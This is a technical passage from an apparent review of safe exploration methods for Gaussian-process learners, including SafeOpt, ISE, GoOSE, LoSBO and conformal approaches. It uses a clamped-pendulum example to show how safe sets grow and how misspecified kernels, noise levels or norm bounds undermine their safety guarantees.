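A second measurement at 15 degrees has a wide safety margin, but it hardly enlarges the safe set. If the clamped pendulum's safety sensor reads 1 again, the edges of the set, at 12.8 and 17.2 degrees, each move outwards by 0.04 degrees. Even infinitely many readings at 15 degrees would move each edge by only 0.08 degrees, because the uncertainty at the edges comes mostly from their distance to the data.

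If the learner instead measures at the lower edge and also gets 1, that edge moves from 12.8 to 10.6 degrees. The upper edge is nearer the forbidden band, so a reading there would probably be lower. A reading of 0.5 at 17.2 degrees would extend the safe set only to 18.0 degrees.

The measurements that enlarge the safe set most are those with the least safety margin, at its edge, where the modelled chance of danger is still 5 per cent. The main objection to a criterion that stays near the data is that it tends to miss these measurements. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues concede this with the example of a humanoid that can't learn to run from data about standing.

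### How a safe set grows

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, prove that once a learner has found the largest zone its model can certify as safe, the zone can grow only if the model becomes more certain about something outside it. Since all the data come from inside the zone, the learner needs some assumption of continuity to infer anything about points outside. A GP kernel can provide this assumption, as can a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change.

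SafeOpt, the method of Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, uses both. It looks for the input with the highest value of an unknown function $f$ without ever measuring one where $f$ is below a threshold $h$. One application is spinal-cord stimulation, where some stimulation patterns could hurt the patient. The learner starts from a seed set with at least one safe input. The GP gives every input a lower confidence bound $\ell_t(x)$ and an upper one $u_t(x)$, and the safe set in round $t$ is

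$$S_t=\bigcup_{x\in S_{t-1}}\{x' : \ell_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h\},$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant and $d$ measures distance. On the clamped pendulum, the lower bound at 15 degrees is about 0.8 and the threshold is 0. If the safety signal can't change by more than 0.2 per degree, every angle within 4 degrees of 15 is safe. If the limit is 0.4 per degree, the learner can vouch only for angles within 2 degrees. Sui and colleagues add that the learner can also certify an input directly when the GP's own lower bound there is above the threshold, as in the pendulum calculations above.

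SafeOpt chooses between two kinds of safe input, expanders and potential maximisers, and measures the one with the widest confidence interval. An expander is an input that would add at least one new input to the safe set if its true value equalled its *upper* confidence bound. A potential maximiser is an input that could still be the best. SafeOpt therefore ignores uncertain inputs that could neither enlarge the safe set nor be the optimum.

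With probability at least $1-\delta$, every measurement is safe, and after enough rounds the learner finds an input within $\varepsilon$ of the best one it can reach. The reachable set starts as the seed set and grows by repeatedly adding every input that the Lipschitz limit would certify if $f$ were known to within $\varepsilon$ on the current set, until nothing changes. Angles above 30 degrees are harmless on the pendulum, but a learner starting from 15 degrees can't reach them, because it would first have to certify angles inside the forbidden band.

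The confidence intervals in the theorem are extremely wide. They extend $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations either side of the mean, with

$$\beta_t = 2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta).$$

$B$ is an upper bound on the squared norm of $f$, and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements could give about $f$. With $B=1$, $\gamma_t=5$ and $\delta=0.05$, the interval in round 10 extends about 470 standard deviations each way. A safe set based on this interval would hardly grow, so people use much narrower intervals in practice.

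SafeOpt assumes that each measurement has no effect on what the learner can do next. This assumption suits robots if an input is a controller setting rather than a state. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) tunes a flying robot's controller this way and describes the work as the first use of safe Bayesian optimisation on a real robot. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several constraints.

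### Scoring what a measurement reveals about safety

SafeOpt measures uncertain expanders because a better estimate there may certify something new. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, score that benefit directly. Let $\Psi(z)$ be 1 if input $z$ is safe and 0 if it isn't. If $p$ is the probability that $z$ is unsafe, the entropy of $\Psi(z)$ is

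$$H[\Psi(z)]=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

This is highest, at 0.69 nats, when the two outcomes are equally likely. It is near zero when the model is sure that $z$ is safe *or* sure that it is unsafe. The method, called ISE, chooses the safe input $x$ that solves

$$\max_{x\in S_n}\;\max_{z}\;\Big(H[\Psi(z)]-\mathbb{E}_y\,H[\Psi(z)\mid x,y]\Big),$$

where $y$ is the reading that the learner might get at $x$. The expression in brackets is the mutual information between the reading and the safety of $z$. The learner can measure only at safe inputs, but $z$ can be anywhere.

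The average over $y$ has no simple formula, so Bottero and colleagues approximate the entropy by $\log 2\cdot e^{-cm^2}$, where $m$ is the mean of the safety GP at $z$ divided by its standard deviation and $c=1/(\pi\log 2)\approx 0.46$. The score then depends on only two quantities, $m$ and the fraction $q$ of the variance at $z$ that a reading at $x$ would remove:

$$\log 2\left[e^{-cm^2}-\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{1+(2c-1)q}}\;\exp\left(\frac{-cm^2}{1+(2c-1)q}\right)\right].$$

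The score is high only when the safety of $z$ is in doubt ($m$ near zero) and a reading is highly informative about it ($q$ near one). A $z$ deep inside the safe set fails the first condition, and a $z$ far outside fails the second because nothing in the safe set correlates with it. The best $z$ is usually just outside the edge of the safe set, and the safe input most informative about it is usually at the edge.

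On the clamped pendulum, a measurement at 12.8 degrees gives 0.43 nats of information about whether 11.2 degrees is safe. A second measurement at 15 degrees gives at most 0.003 nats about whether any single angle is safe.

Maximizing entropy within the safe set would also select an edge here, so ISE has no advantage in this example. The two rules differ when the sensor is noisier in some places than others. If the noise variance were 1 above 15 degrees and 0.01 elsewhere, the posterior variance at the two edges would still be equal, so they would tie on entropy. The ISE score at the upper edge would fall to about 0.05, so the learner would sample the lower edge.

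Bottero and colleagues prove that if the safe set stops growing, the variance everywhere inside it eventually falls below any chosen level, so the learner can't permanently overlook a place that might have let the set expand. This result doesn't establish how large the set becomes, but *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to show that ISE classifies as safe the largest region one could hope to learn about safely.

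The 2022 experiments mainly compared ISE with StageOpt, which expands the safe set by SafeOpt's rule before looking for the optimum. On 100 random functions of two inputs, ISE certified at least as much of the space as the best version of StageOpt. ISE did about as well as a simpler rule that finds expanders from the GP without a Lipschitz constant. StageOpt's results depended heavily on the Lipschitz constant. StageOpt found no expanders near the threshold when the constant was too high. A constant that was too low made almost every point count as an expander, so the learner took measurements where there was nothing to gain.

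ISE also explored the settings of a pendulum controller, with a limit on how fast the pendulum could swing, and eventually certified the entire true safe set. On a cart-pole controller with three settings, it was no more efficient than StageOpt. Its advantage was clearer on problems with nine and ten inputs where the noise differed between two halves of the space. Over 70 runs, ISE got further from the starting point and found better safe values, while the methods that ignored the noise stayed near the start.

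These gains didn't come from greater caution. All the methods used a confidence interval of two standard deviations, and their rates of safety violations were similar. That interval covers each measurement separately, not the whole run. ISE must search over $x$ and $z$ together, which doubles the number of dimensions. For the largest problems, Bottero and colleagues restricted each search to a random line.

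### Exploring only where the task leads

A learner doesn't need to know the whole safe set to do most tasks. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) therefore prioritize the task. Their method, GoOSE, wraps around any existing learning algorithm, including one that ignores safety.

GoOSE keeps a pessimistic set of inputs that are safe with high probability and a larger, optimistic set of inputs that could still prove safe. The wrapped algorithm suggests an input from the optimistic set. If the suggestion is also in the pessimistic set, the learner measures it. Otherwise, the learner measures safe inputs that could help certify the suggestion, until the suggestion joins the pessimistic set or drops out of the optimistic one. If it drops out, the algorithm suggests another input.

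If the task requires 11 degrees on the clamped pendulum, one reading of 1 at the lower edge is enough to certify that angle as safe. The learner never needs to go near 17.2 degrees, where a measurement brings it closer to the forbidden band. If the task requires 22 degrees, the learner explores the upper edge until its readings rule out 22 degrees.

For a system that moves between states, GoOSE also requires a safe route to each state and a safe route back, so it excludes a safe state if every way out passes through unsafe ones. The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every visited state is safe. It also limits the number of safety measurements to what a full exploration of the safe set might need, and GoOSE takes that many only if the task requires it.

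Turchetta and colleagues tested GoOSE on 800 random grid worlds, where the learner had to find a safe path to a goal. It needed about 2.5 times fewer samples than SMDP, an earlier safe method that ignores the goal. They also simulated a Mars rover on real terrain data. The rover can climb 30-degree slopes, but they limited it to 25 degrees. The next table compares GoOSE with SEO, a goal-directed method that doesn't guarantee finding a path, and gives each result as a percentage of SMDP's.

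| | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Samples before the first safe path | 30% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration route | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per step | 37.8% | 518% |

The rover travelled much less with SEO than with GoOSE because SEO is designed to minimise travel and GoOSE to minimise samples. The rover also had a good prior, because Turchetta and colleagues fitted the kernel to each site with 1,000 noisy measurements from random locations. On a real mission, these measurements might come from satellite images.

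### Learning about places the learner can't visit

Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Active Learning*, treat safe exploration as a case of a more general problem. The learner wants to know $f$ on a target set $\mathcal{A}$ but can measure only in an accessible set $\mathcal{S}$, and the two needn't overlap. Their main rule, ITL, chooses

$$\max_{x\in\mathcal{S}}\; I\big(f_{\mathcal{A}};\,y_x\mid\text{data}\big),$$

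the measurement with the most information about all the target values together. A variant, VTL, minimises the sum of the variances that remain at the targets. If the target set contains the whole accessible set and the noise is uniform, ITL chooses the most uncertain input, so the maximum-entropy criterion is the special case in which the learner has no particular target.

How much can a learner find out about a place it may never enter? Hübotter and colleagues call the variance that would remain at $x$ after learning $f$ perfectly throughout $\mathcal{S}$ the irreducible uncertainty, $\eta^2_{\mathcal{S}}(x)$. Under certain conditions, after $n$ measurements,

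$$\sigma_n^2(x)\;\le\;\eta^2_{\mathcal{S}}(x)+C\,\frac{\gamma_{\mathcal{A},\mathcal{S}}(n)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\gamma_{\mathcal{A},\mathcal{S}}(n)$ is the most information that $n$ accessible measurements can give about the targets. The second term shrinks to zero for many common kernels, and usually does so faster when the target set is small.

The irreducible term depends on the kernel. Suppose we had exact torque measurements at every angle up to 17.2 degrees. With the kernel $e^{-|x-x'|/\ell}$, which produces jagged functions, and a length-scale of 5 degrees, the variance at 20 degrees can't fall below 0.67. With the squared-exponential kernel, it could in principle fall to zero, because functions from that GP are so smooth that their values on any interval determine them everywhere. Real readings are too noisy to reach zero variance, but the comparison shows how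 much of the model's certainty beyond the edge comes from the designer's choice of kernel.

For safe optimisation, Hübotter and colleagues let $\mathcal{S}$ be the inputs that are safe with high probability, and $\mathcal{A}$ every input that might still be both safe and optimal. A measurement at the edge of $\mathcal{S}$ then scores well only if a safe optimum may lie beyond it. On two artificial problems and on tuning a quadcopter's controller, ITL and VTL did as well as SafeOpt and ISE or better, without violating the constraints. Hübotter and colleagues attribute this to more directed expansion, since SafeOpt expands even towards regions already known to be poor, and ISE expands without weighing expansion against the search for the optimum. VTL did slightly better than ITL, probably because an input joins the safe set when its own variance falls, and VTL minimises that variance.

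### Where growth stops

Yang and colleagues ask how large a safe region could become in a moving system under any exploration strategy. Their feasible zone is a set of state–action pairs from which the learner can stay within its limits forever. Instead of a GP, they use a model that lists every next state still possible for each state and action. A pair belongs to the zone only if all of those next states are acceptable.

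Safe equilibrium exploration alternates between two steps. It computes the largest feasible zone under the current model, then records the outcome of every state-action pair in that zone and uses a Lipschitz constant to rule out outcomes for pairs elsewhere. If the constant is 1.73, two pairs one unit apart must lead to states within 1.73 units of each other. Ruling out more outcomes enlarges the zone, which supplies more data. The process ends in an equilibrium where neither the zone nor the model can improve.

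Yang and colleagues tested the method on small grids and reported no violations. The table gives the share of the largest zone that a learner with perfect knowledge of the system could have used.

| Task | Iterations | Share of the true zone found |
|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (a mass pushed along a line) | 8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 14 | 52% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 10 | 96% |

The missing half of the pendulum's zone may be impossible to certify from inside, or the method may have missed it. Finding every possibility that the Lipschitz limit rules out is computationally intractable, so the algorithm uses a faster test that fails to eliminate some of them.

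Growth also depended sharply on the assumed Lipschitz constant. The double integrator's true constant was 1.73. The learner still found the entire zone with an estimate of 1.90, but only 1.1 per cent of it with 2.00. Part of this drop is probably due to the grid, since states are whole numbers and any constant from 1.42 to just under 2 rules out the same next states for adjacent pairs. But the pendulum showed a similar drop, from 52 to 8.6 per cent, when the constant rose from 3 to 4. Starting knowledge mattered as much. The learner found the entire zone when it began with exact knowledge of the double integrator for small actions within two units of its resting state, but only 0.4 per cent when that knowledge covered one unit.

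The method needs no acquisition function, because it tries every action in every state of the zone. That is feasible on a small grid without random disturbances, where the learner can start in any state. A real learner has to choose which actions to try and where, and its criterion determines whether it ever collects the data needed to enlarge the zone.

### What the leave-one-out and bootstrap criteria would choose

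Suppose the learner on the clamped pendulum has one torque reading of 0.5 and one safety reading of 1, both at 15 degrees, and may measure anywhere in the safe set. The last column assumes that the next safety reading is also 1.

| Next measurement | Leave-one-out score | Most information about the safety of another angle | Lower edge of the safe set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 60 | 0.003 nats | 12.8° |
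| 12.8° | 2.0 | 0.43 nats | 10.6° |

Leave-one-out selects 15 degrees and keeps selecting it however many times the learner measures there. When all the readings are at one angle, removing any of them changes the prediction most at that angle and steadily less further away, whatever their values. The bootstrap criterion compares predictions from two halves of the data, and their difference is also largest at that angle and shrinks with distance. A learner that starts from a single safe point and maximises either score exactly will therefore never leave it, and the edges of its safe set will never move more than 0.08 degrees from where they started.

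Both scores extend beyond the data only about as far as the kernel does. A longer length-scale would extend this range, but the scores would still be highest at the data.

Leave-one-out scores an input by how much existing readings affect the prediction there, whereas ISE and ITL score it by how much a new reading there would affect predictions elsewhere. Hübotter and colleagues raise a related problem with influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a training point and are sometimes used to select data for neural networks. Such methods implicitly assume that two points with equal scores help twice as much as one, which is false if one point duplicates the other. SAMBA avoids this error between rollouts by recomputing its scores as data arrive, but summing the scores within a planned rollout still double-counts repeated visits to the same state.

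A moving system may still expand the region where it has data under these criteria, because something else pushes it outwards. In SAMBA, for instance, the task cost pulls the learner towards its goal. Disturbances can also carry the learner into new states. Because the criteria favour isolated readings, an accidental torque reading at 11 degrees would lead the learner to go back and fill in the gap, which would enlarge the region with data.

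That region isn't a safe set, though, because the scores contain no safety threshold. An accidental reading at 19 degrees would attract the learner in the same way as one at 11, although 19 is only a degree from the forbidden band. Computing the scores from the safety GP wouldn't solve this, because the leave-one-out score depends on the square of each residual. A reading three standard deviations safer than predicted therefore raises the score as much as one three standard deviations more dangerous.

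## What happens when the model's uncertainty is wrong?

The clamped pendulum's safe set runs from 12.8 to 17.2 degrees only because the safety GP has a length-scale of 5 degrees. With a length-scale of 10 and the same reading, it would run from 10.6 to 19.4. If 5 is the right value, the probability of safety at 19.4 degrees is 52 per cent, not the 95 per cent computed with a length-scale of 10. With a length-scale of about 11.5, the safe set would reach the forbidden band.

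### Wrong length-scales and noise levels

The acquisition functions use the same variances, so a wrong length-scale changes their scores too. The next table gives the scores at 25 degrees after a reading of 0.5 at 15 degrees. The bootstrap score also uses a reading of 0.4 at 10 degrees.

| Score at 25° | Length-scale 5° | Length-scale 10° |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.41 | 1.19 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.0024 | 0.13 |
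| Bootstrap | 0.0021 | 0.049 |

A length-scale that is too long lowers the entropy score at unvisited angles, as in the earlier refitting example, and the effect is larger between readings. With one reading at 15 degrees and one at 35, on either side of the band, the posterior variance at 25 is 0.96 for a length-scale of 5 but only 0.04 for a length-scale of 20. A learner that maximises entropy would then be unlikely to sample the band, which is safer but leaves the model's confident prediction there untested.

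With a longer length-scale, old readings influence predictions further away, so the leave-one-out and bootstrap scores rise at the same rate. For a single reading, doubling the length-scale doubles the distance at which the leave-one-out score reaches any given value.

A length-scale that is too short shrinks the safe set and slows exploration. It also makes neighbouring readings look unrelated, so more of them count as isolated and get high leave-one-out and bootstrap scores, whether or not they are safe.

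A wrong noise level does the most harm where the learner has data. Suppose the safety sensor's noise variance is 0.25, but the GP assumes 0.01. After one reading of 1 at 15 degrees, the GP calculates a probability above 99.9 per cent that this angle is safe. With the right noise level, the probability would be 81 per cent.

If the torque sensor has the same fault, ten torque readings at 15 degrees scatter far more than the model predicts. The leave-one-out score there rises from about 0.06 to 1.4, and the bootstrap score rises from about 1 to 25, roughly the ratio of the true noise variance to the assumed one. The entropy score doesn't change because it doesn't depend on the measured values. Overstating the noise lowers the leave-one-out and bootstrap scores where readings are clustered and makes the safe set smaller than it needs to be.

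### A kernel that removes the caution

The leave-one-out score falls to zero far from the data only if the kernel does. The linear kernel, $k(x,x')=xx'$, is a simple example of one that doesn't. It describes a line through the origin, $f(x)=\theta x$, whose unknown slope $\theta$ has prior variance 1.

Let $m$ and $v$ be the mean and variance of the slope given all the readings, and $m_{-i}$ and $v_{-i}$ the same quantities without reading $i$. The prediction at a candidate $x_*$ then has mean $m x_*$ and variance $v x_*^2$. The leave-one-out term is

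$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{-i}\,\|\,p)=\frac12\left[\frac{(m_{-i}-m)^2x_*^2}{v x_*^2}+\frac{v_{-i}x_*^2}{v x_*^2}-\log\frac{v_{-i}x_*^2}{v x_*^2}-1\right].$$

Every $x_*^2$ cancels, so the score is the same at every input except zero, where the model has no uncertainty. The same cancellation happens in the bootstrap criterion. The scores below are for readings of 0.5 at $x=1$ and 0.9 at $x=2$, with a noise variance of 0.01.

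| $x_*$ | Entropy | Leave-one-out | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 3.6 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Here, the leave-one-out criterion does not favor an input near the data over one a hundred times further away. A polynomial kernel has much the same effect, because far from the data its highest power dominates the prediction and the score levels off at a positive value.

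A polynomial kernel can be the right choice. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) compared kernels on a simulated system whose unknown part was quadratic. Nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 100 per cent of the time with a quadratic kernel, but only 34 per cent of the time with the squared-exponential kernel. The quadratic kernel therefore gave reliable uncertainty estimates, but the leave-one-out score is no longer cautious when used with it.

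A repeating kernel causes a different problem. The fast approximation by Jagdt and colleagues has a fixed period, so a candidate exactly one period away from the data would get the same leave-one-out score as one at the data. They note that the repetition has a negligible effect on predictions if the period is sufficiently longer than the region of interest.

### What a uniform error bound promises

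An ordinary 95 per cent interval applies to one input at one time. A safe learner checks many inputs after every measurement, and a single wrong interval can be enough to cause an accident. A uniform error bound covers all of them together:

$$P\big(|f(x)-\mu_n(x)|\le\beta_n\sigma_n(x)\ \text{for all }x\text{ and }n\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

For a full GP, Jagdt and colleagues give the multiplier

$$\beta_n=B+\frac{R}{\sigma_\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac1\delta\sqrt{\det\left(I+\frac{K}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\right)}\right)}.$$

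As in the constrained methods above, $B$ is an upper bound on the function's norm. $R$ limits the size of the noise, and for normal noise it equals the standard deviation. The designer has to know both, and the function must belong to the kernel's function space.

Under those assumptions, the probability in the guarantee is only over the noise. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* notes that an adversary could choose the function, as long as its norm stays within the assumed bound. The learner may also choose each input based on earlier readings, so active data collection doesn't by itself invalidate the guarantee, provided the kernel stays fixed.

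A larger confidence multiplier makes the safe set much smaller. The pendulum's safety signal is 1 at 15 degrees, which is 3 above its prior mean of −2. With a signal variance of 1, the norm of the function obtained by subtracting the prior mean from the signal must therefore be at least 3. With $B=3$, $R=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the multiplier after one reading is 6.3, and the safe set shrinks to 14.4–15.6 degrees.

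### Why nobody knows the norm

The norm depends on the length-scale. Suppose the safety signal is 1 at 15 degrees, 0 at 20 and −1 at 25. The difference between any function that passes through these values and the prior mean of −2 has a norm of at least 3.07 for a length-scale of 5, 3.37 for 10 and 4.8 for 20. A bound of $B=3.2$ might be valid for a length-scale of 5 but is false for the other two.

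These figures are only lower limits, because the function could take any values between the three angles. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reviewed the known ways to express the norm and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into an upper bound. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about typical engineering knowledge. A mismatch in the length-scale can even put the function outside the kernel's space, in which case no finite $B$ is valid.

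A huge $B$ makes the intervals so wide that the learner may find nothing new to certify, and Fiedler and colleagues add that users can't judge what counts as huge. *PACSBO* (2024) instead estimates the norm from the data, and does so locally so that the learner can explore less cautiously where the function is smooth. Users then don't need to know $B$ beforehand, but the function must still belong to the kernel's space, and an estimate that is too low can lead to unsafe exploration.

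### Fitting the kernel to actively chosen data

With few readings, a likelihood fit may not distinguish short length-scales from long ones. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, warn that the fitted length-scale can then be too long, which makes the error bars grow too slowly away from the data.

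The acquisition function affects how well the learner can estimate the length-scale. A learner that follows leave-one-out from a single safe point keeps measuring at 15 degrees. Readings at one angle have the same likelihood under every length-scale, so they give no information about the length-scale. Maximum-entropy exploration spreads its readings out. Similar values at distant angles can suggest a long length-scale, but if the values are unrelated, the learner can't distinguish between length-scales much shorter than the spacing between readings.

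A safety constraint adds another difficulty, because all the readings come from the region that the model already considers safe. If the function is smooth there and changes abruptly outside, the fit favours a long length-scale, which enlarges the safe set. The learner may then discover the abrupt change only by making an unsafe measurement. The uniform bound doesn't cover a length-scale fitted to the readings, because it assumes a kernel chosen before the data.

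### How often nominally safe methods failed

Fiedler and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the theoretical multiplier with a heuristic, commonly 2, 3 or 4. They tested a multiplier of 2 on 100 random functions with a norm of 10. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings and gave the GP the correct kernel and length-scale. The true function left the band somewhere in 27 per cent of the data sets on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points between functions.

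A function can leave the confidence band without causing a safety violation, so SafeOpt itself was also run 10,000 times on one function generated in the same way. The runs started from a safe point and used a Lipschitz constant slightly higher than the true one.

| Multiplier | Runs with an unsafe measurement |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 (29%) |
| Theoretical, with the norm understated as 2.5 | 1,338 (13%) |
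| Theoretical, with the true norm | 0 |

Both versions of the theoretical multiplier were set to allow a failure probability of 1 per cent. Understating the norm led to failures 13 times as often as that. These rates apply to one function, so they don't predict how often a real machine would fail, but the comparison isolates the cause well because the kernel was correct in all three cases. A refitted or mistaken kernel would have added another source of error.

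Capone and colleagues studied uncertain kernel settings by fitting GPs to standard data sets and counting how many test readings fell outside the error band. Their "robust" method takes a range that contains the true length-scales with 95 per cent probability, given the data, and uses the variance from the shortest length-scales in that range. The fully Bayesian method averages predictions over many plausible settings.

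| Data set | Training points | Ordinary GP | Fully Bayesian GP | Robust band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 50 | 41% | 36% | 19% |
| Boston house prices | 450 | 48% | 44% | 35% |
| Wine quality | 200 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Sarcos robot arm | 850 | 98% | 76% | 8% |
| Sarcos robot arm | 10,000 | 97% | Too slow to run | 1% |

The band reached about 1.4 standard deviations either side of the mean, so a well-calibrated GP with normal errors would miss about 16 per cent of the time. Misses of 40 per cent or more therefore mean the model was badly overconfident, although noise may explain some of them because the formula compares noisy readings with uncertainty about the underlying function. The house-price results show that more data didn't reliably help.

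Using the shortest plausible length-scale is a sensible precaution. If the pendulum's length-scale lay between 5 and 10 degrees, the robust band would use the variance computed with 5 degrees. But the theorem behind the band also multiplies its width by a factor that grows with the uncertainty in each length-scale. If each could vary by a factor of two, the multiplier would be 1.4 for one input and 11 for seven. The theorem adds another large term to allow for changes in the mean. Capone and colleagues left both out of their experiments because the resulting bands would have been too wide, so the theorem doesn't apply to those results. The method also assumes that the family of kernels is right, so it can't correct for using a squared-exponential kernel on a function with a sudden jump.

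### Inflating the variance

Tonini and colleagues propose a more direct correction. They learn the part of a system's dynamics that a known linear model leaves out, and require the controller to keep the state in a region where it can remain. On data held back from the fit, they look for a factor $\gamma^*\ge1$ such that

$$\mu(x)\pm1.96\sqrt{\gamma^*}\,\sigma(x)$$

contains at least 95 per cent of the values. The controller then uses $\sqrt{\gamma^*}\,\sigma$ in its safety constraint.

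This correction may need to be large. For the squared-exponential kernel, with its 34 per cent coverage, $\gamma^*$ would be about 20 if the errors were normal, making every interval four and a half times as wide. On a simulated system of three connected water tanks, the same kernel covered 54 per cent for one tank, which would require a $\gamma^*$ of about 7. For that tank, a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions, covered 94 per cent, while the quadratic kernel that had been perfect on the first system covered only 82 per cent.

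GP approximations that need less computation can also make the model's uncertainty wrong. In one comparison on the quadratic system, a full GP covered 90 per cent, while sparse approximations with 20 to 40 summary points covered only 5 to 15 per cent.

Calibration improves the safety constraint but has little effect on the entropy criterion. Multiplying every variance by $\gamma^*$ adds $\tfrac12\log\gamma^*$ to every entropy, so the ranking of single inputs stays the same. In the leave-one-out score, the same scaling divides the part from shifts in the mean by $\gamma^*$ and leaves the part from changes in the variance unchanged. With the understated noise in the pendulum example, a factor of 25 would bring the score at the ten crowded readings back to 0.06, but an isolated reading would still score highly.

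A single factor also can't correct errors that differ from place to place. If the held-back readings were all taken between 13 and 17 degrees, a GP with too long a length-scale may predict them well. The calibration then gives $\gamma^*=1$, however wrong the GP is at 25 degrees. Even a correct coverage of 95 per cent is an average, so all the errors could lie at the edge of the safe set, where the learner would measure next.

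Tonini and colleagues report no constraint violations on either system. This is encouraging but is weak evidence about calibration, because the factor was optional and they don't compare runs with and without it. On the quadratic system, coverage was only 37 per cent in the first three of twelve rounds, yet the controller stayed within its limits. The linear model and its stabilising controller may have provided much of the safety. Tonini and colleagues acknowledge that an underestimated variance can make the certified region too large, and recommend regular coverage checks.

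### Faster safety checks with the same model

The safety bounds of Tebbe and colleagues deal with a different error, the one that comes from estimating a small probability with too few random draws. Let $Z_t$ be the GP's prediction of the safety signal at point $t$ of a trajectory, with mean $\mu_t>0$. The trajectory is unsafe if $Z_t$ falls to zero anywhere, which is the same as

$$X_t=\frac{\mu_t-Z_t}{\mu_t}$$

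reaching 1. This rescaled process has a mean of zero, so the inequality for GP maxima applies to it:

$$P(\text{unsafe})\le1-\Phi\left(\frac{1-\tilde m}{\tilde\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\tilde m$ is the median of the highest value of $X_t$ along the trajectory, $\tilde\sigma$ is the largest standard deviation of $X_t$ along the trajectory, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If $\tilde m$ were 0.2 and $\tilde\sigma$ were 0.25, the risk would be at most 0.07 per cent.

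The algorithm starts with 100 random draws and doubles the number until it can classify the trajectory with the required confidence. A hybrid version also counts unsafe draws directly and accepts the result of whichever method reaches a classification first. In the fuel-injection task, with an allowed risk of 0.1 per cent per trajectory, the hybrid explored about 134 trajectories in the time ordinary sampling took to explore 12 or 13. It raised the share of the input space correctly classified as safe or unsafe from 50 to 62 per cent.

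The learner still made unsafe measurements. The table gives averages over ten runs of the hybrid. The last column is the average number of unsafe trajectories the allowed risk would permit if the GP were right.

| Allowed risk per trajectory | Trajectories | Unsafe training points | Unsafe trajectories permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| 1% | 136 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 134 | 10.8 | 0.13 |

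The last two columns aren't directly comparable, because one trajectory may contribute several unsafe points and the counts varied a lot between runs. But cutting the allowed risk by a factor of 100 reduced the number of unsafe points per trajectory by only about a third. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this, since the algorithm controls it. More likely, the GP's probabilities were wrong. The bound is based on the GP's posterior, so computing it more accurately can't correct a wrong length-scale or noise level.

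### Taking the GP out of the safety check

Fiedler and colleagues separate safety from the GP altogether. Their method, LoSBO, certifies an input $x'$ from a reading $y$ at $x$ if

$$y-E-L\,d(x,x')\ge h,$$

where $E$ is the largest possible noise, $L$ is the Lipschitz constant and $h$ is the safety threshold. The GP only decides which certified input to measure next, so refitting its kernel can slow exploration but can't make it unsafe. In their tests, LoSBO also performed better than SafeOpt with a valid theoretical multiplier on several classes of function.

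With $E=0.3$, $L=0.2$ per degree and a reading of 1 at 15 degrees, LoSBO would certify angles up to 18.5 degrees on the pendulum. The same method would work with entropy, leave-one-out or bootstrap as the acquisition function.

The remaining assumptions are easier to interpret, but the designer can still get them wrong. If the safety signal falls faster than $L$ allows, the learner may certify an unsafe angle. The noise limit $E$ must also be a true maximum, which normally distributed noise doesn't have. If $E$ is set to three standard deviations, there is about a 13 per cent chance that at least one of 100 readings exceeds the true value by more than $E$. LoSBO also loses SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best reachable input, although Fiedler and colleagues saw no failure to explore in their experiments.

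If some failures are tolerable, the designer can get a safety guarantee without making assumptions about the safety function. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, use feedback from past measurements to adjust the GP's intervals, which keeps the share of unsafe measurements below a chosen level. If the feedback is noisy, the guarantee holds with a chosen probability and requires a known limit on how likely large errors are. Allowing five unsafe measurements in 100 may suit a search for drug molecules, one of their examples, where the aim is to keep the number with side effects low, but it wouldn't protect a pendulum that breaks the first time it enters the forbidden band.
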